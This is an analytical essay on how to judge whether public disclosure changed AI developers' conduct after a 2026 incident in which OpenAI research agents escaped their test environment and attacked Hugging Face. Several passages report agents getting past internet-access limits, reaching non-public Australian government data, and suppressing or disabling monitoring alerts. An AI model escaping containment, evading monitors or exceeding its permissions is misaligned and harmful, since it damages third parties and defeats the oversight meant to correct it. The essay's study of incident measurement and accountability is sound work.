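If on-time testing rises from 50% to 80% among developers that the law covers, and from 52% to 70% among those it doesn't, the estimated effect is 30 − 18 = 12 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the covered developers would credit the law with all 30. The calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the law, which is easier to believe if their testing rates had changed by similar amounts for several years before the law. It also assumes that the law had no effect on the developers it didn't cover. If they improved because they expected the law to cover them next, 12 is too low.

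The outcome should come from a source other than the developers' reports, because disclosure often makes people look harder for problems. Say Harrow's AI agents escape from their test environment 40 times in a year and staff notice a quarter of the escapes, so Harrow reports 10. The next year there are only 20 escapes, but staff notice three-quarters of them, and Harrow reports 15. The reports got worse while the conduct got better. (American chemical companies had the opposite problem, since some of them cut their reported pollution just by changing how they calculated it.)

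Harm can also move to an organization that doesn't have to report it. If escapes at Harrow fall by 20 but a contractor that now runs its riskiest tests has 15 more, total escapes have fallen by only 5.

That leaves other possible causes, such as a legal threat, a commercial motive or a technical reason. The most useful evidence is whatever would look different depending on the cause:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if publicity was the cause ÷ chance of it if something else was)

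Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that publicity made Harrow fix a fault, then finds an email ordering the repair a week before anyone outside the company knew of the fault. Such an email might exist in 60% of cases where Harrow acted for its own reasons and 5% of cases where it acted because of publicity. The odds that publicity caused the repair then fall to 1 to 12, or about an 8% chance. A press release about Harrow's commitment to safety would hardly change the odds, because Harrow would issue one either way.

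### How the break-in at Hugging Face became public

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems when agents running on these models escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards, and a research model that the company used only internally was mainly responsible for the incident. METR and Redwood later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

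Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the intrusion by an autonomous AI system, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company didn't yet know whose model was behind it. OpenAI (2026) identified itself as the model's developer five days later.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
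|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that leads to the attack emerges in OpenAI's research environment. |
| June | OpenAI's models access non-public data on Australian government websites. |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without naming OpenAI. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 29 July | OpenAI says METR and Redwood are assessing the models' behaviour. |
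| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its own models breached three organisations. |
| Early August | A group of state attorneys general tells OpenAI to stop the testing until it can show that it's safe. |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the attack at Black Hat, a security conference. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training. |
| 24 August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report; METR and Redwood publish a 91-page one. |
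| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into the break-in. |
| 20–25 September | An agent gets past limits on its internet access, and OpenAI pauses much of the work on its most capable models. |
| 28 September | Newspapers report that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. |
| 30 September | An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry into several AI companies. |
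| September or October (reports differ) | California subpoenas OpenAI. |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI. |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to California, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from OpenAI's Black Hat talk. In his version, OpenAI had already investigated and was asking Hugging Face to cancel some credentials when it learned that Hugging Face had done so. In both accounts, private contact with Hugging Face mattered, so OpenAI might have discovered its responsibility even if Hugging Face had published nothing.

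The public notice probably made it harder for OpenAI to keep quiet, because Hugging Face was still looking for the culprit and might have found it. Exposure is therefore the best explanation for OpenAI's announcement, but confidence in it should be only moderate because OpenAI may have thought it had to tell people anyway.

The timing weakens the case that legal pressure led to the August reports. OpenAI said on 29 July that it was preparing a technical report, before the states wrote their letter and almost four weeks before Alabama's subpoena. The letter may still have affected the report's contents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so their independent analysis didn't cover any earlier escapes.

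### Looking for a baseline and a comparison

OpenAI's own reports provide part of a baseline. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the August report, traces the agents' behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that models were getting out of their test environments.

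OpenAI already used monitoring on its public products that would have detected the attack, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company admitted that it hadn't monitored its research agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). So OpenAI probably promised stronger monitoring in August because the break-in had changed its priorities, not because someone had just invented a better method.

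The break-in and the news of it came only days apart, but they are separate causes. OpenAI might have improved its monitoring because 700 of its agents had attacked another company, even if nobody else had found out. Security needs explain the new monitoring better than publicity does, though publicity may have made OpenAI act sooner or promise more.

A comparison group that hadn't heard the news would help, but every frontier developer had heard it. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it also stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Subtracting Anthropic's change from OpenAI's might give a result close to zero even if publicity had greatly affected both companies.

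It might be better to compare how quickly OpenAI responded to publicised and unpublicised incidents. The company has told California about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents during testing, and many of them never made the news. Publicity probably made little difference if OpenAI fixed the causes of both kinds of incident equally quickly, but it probably mattered if the company moved quickly only after the public ones. An evaluator would need to know when OpenAI discovered each incident and fixed its cause, and when outsiders learned of it. They would also have to compare incidents of similar seriousness, since a company has good reason to respond faster to an attack than to a harmless lapse.

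### Two pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The states' letter is one possible cause. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that the attorneys general demanded a stop to the testing that led to the breach until the company can show that it's safe. But they were asking about testing, and OpenAI paused training. The company also had a technical reason for caution. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's most dangerous level of cyber capability.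 Security needs are therefore the best explanation for the August pause, though our confidence in this is moderate. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it would have paused for as long if the break-in had stayed secret.

The September pause looks more like a response to OpenAI's own monitoring. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and, within five days, said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. But the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents over the summer that OpenAI had only just disclosed.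 OpenAI's account needs some independent support because a company would prefer people to think it acted on its own findings. Its internal messages from 20 to 25 September would probably show what prompted the pause.

OpenAI's own tests are also the most likely reason it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model didn't reliably keep to what it had permission to do. A model with that fault could do expensive damage to customers, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. It's harder to know whether OpenAI would have released the same model a year earlier. An evaluator could run the same test on models OpenAI had released. If those did equally badly, the company's standards had changed, and the July break-in or the publicity might explain why. If they did much better, the new model's behaviour would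 be enough to explain the decision.

Even if publicity caused all three decisions, the risk may not have fallen. A pause delays the work, and the risk afterwards depends on what the company changes in the meantime. The September incident happened less than four weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, so the August measures hadn't prevented every escape. To judge whether escapes had become rarer, an evaluator would want the number of escapes per million hours of agent activity, counted the same way before and after, because OpenAI's agents may also have been doing more work.

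Monitoring records alone may not be enough for that count. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, noted this in the lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month without alerts could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the alerts weren't working. An outside team could check by giving agents the same difficult tasks every few months and recording their activity on equipment the agents couldn't reach.

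### Investigations that began for different reasons

The FTC's inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the disclosure can't have started it. The incident may have given the FTC more to investigate. Senator Hawley's inquiry, by contrast, was specifically about the break-in, and exposure almost certainly prompted it.

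OpenAI was also in legal trouble before July. Florida sued it on 1 June, accusing it of hiding the dangers of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) describes a large investigation into how the chatbot treats its users. These earlier actions make it harder to attribute every later subpoena to the break-in. The IPO filing also suggests a commercial motive for OpenAI's openness, since a company hoping to sell shares to the public has good reason to reveal serious problems before investors discover them.

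Disclosure more clearly caused the state investigations that followed the break-in. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said its subpoena concerned OpenAI's lack of oversight and safeguards in the Hugging Face attack. Officials already suspicious of OpenAI probably acted faster than they would have against a company with a clean record, but they could not have asked about the attack without the disclosure.

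### What California is suing over

California sued OpenAI under two general laws, neither written for AI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code and section 3494 of its Civil Code. Section 17200 is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI broke this law by misleading people about its safeguards and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

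The Civil Code section concerns public nuisances, which harm a community or a large number of people. California argues that the danger OpenAI's tests pose to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the tests' social value. It wants the court to order OpenAI to stop, hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties.

The penalties could be small. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts them at $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The court might instead count each misleading statement separately, which could make the total much larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

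Exposure clearly contributed to the suit. Bonta's office used OpenAI's disclosures and press reports as evidence, and it had little reason to investigate this kind of testing before the break-in became public. But California used its legal powers to obtain one of its most important facts. In answers to the attorney general, OpenAI disclosed more than 80 incidents, which NPR reports was a higher figure than any the company had published or outside researchers had found. The incidents are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

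California still doesn't have the full list. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office is inviting anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI says that it has cooperated and published detailed reports, and that California has singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

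The suit might also make companies less open. OpenAI published a long account of its mistakes, and the state used some of it in court. Other developers may decide to publish less, especially if a company that says nothing is harder to sue. An evaluator could check this by comparing how much detail companies give about similar incidents before and after November 2026. One short, vague report wouldn't prove that a company feared a lawsuit, but a general drop in detail would be a bad sign.

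### AI and the midterm elections

AI played a large part in the midterm elections of 3 November, but it's much harder to tell whether the break-in did. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so that majority could include people who were worried about electricity bills and had never heard of Hugging Face.

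A September poll described in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Without a June poll that asked the same question, nobody can say how much the break-in changed public opinion. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway. The break-in may have won some votes, but there's little basis for saying it decided the result.

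The disclosure may have had more influence on what legislators want to do next. Some members of Congress are considering mandatory reports of AI incidents and a "kill switch" that a company could use during a breach. A new House group on AI safety plans to help assess why systems malfunction. But not all of these ideas came from the break-in. Legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, so they must have written most of it beforehand. Lori Trahan, who helped write it, has since been working on a version with broader incident reporting, and the break-in is a more plausible cause of that change. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset has given Congress another reason to distrust the AI industry.

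### Whether one disclosure led to others

Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches dated back to April. Anthropic could therefore have discovered and announced them months earlier. Meta has also said that its systems got into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR, and Google made a disclosure later.

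The other companies may have learned from OpenAI's announcement what to look for in their records. The announcement also made it less embarrassing to confess, because OpenAI had already taken most of the criticism. The states' letter can't explain Anthropic's July disclosure, because the attorneys general sent it in August. But Anthropic had its own plans to sell shares, and it may have owed the affected organisations an explanation whatever OpenAI did.

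OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted Anthropic's. The case is weaker for Meta and Google, because the whole industry was under investigation by the time they spoke. Knowing when each company began searching its records would help a lot. If Anthropic had started in June, for example, the timing of its disclosure would be much weaker evidence.

A series of disclosures may also reduce the pressure on each company. OpenAI has already replied to California that every major developer has the same problem. In the deterrence condition, more disclosures raise p because outsiders find out more often. But they may lower L, because customers can't punish a company by moving to a rival that has had the same kind of accident. Customers might benefit from knowing more, while companies worry less about the next report.

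### What outsiders missed in Australia

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It specialises in AI, noticed the intrusion itself and used its own AI tools to investigate. OpenAI's models also accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to California's complaint, the models accessed non-public Australian government data in June. Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government didn't hear about the access until months later.

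The delay gave the government less chance to investigate while the records were fresh, or to warn anyone affected. It also makes it harder to measure whether disclosure works. An evaluator who counted publicly known incidents at the end of July would have included Hugging Face and missed the Medicare portal, even though the Medicare access came first. When older incidents become public, agents can seem to be getting worse, though companies may only be searching their records more carefully. Evaluators should count incidents by the date they happened, and expect the most recent months to look better than they were.

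If outsiders could see the developer's list, they could estimate how many incidents everyone had missed:

estimated total = (number the developer found × number outsiders found) ÷ number on both lists

Suppose OpenAI has found 80 incidents and outside researchers have found 15, of which 12 are also on OpenAI's list. (The outsiders' figures are invented.) The estimated total is 80 × 15 ÷ 12 = 100. The two lists contain 83 different incidents, so about 17 are still unknown. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But conspicuous attacks are easier for both groups to notice, so the true total would probably be higher. To try this, California would need the detailed list it says OpenAI has refused to provide.
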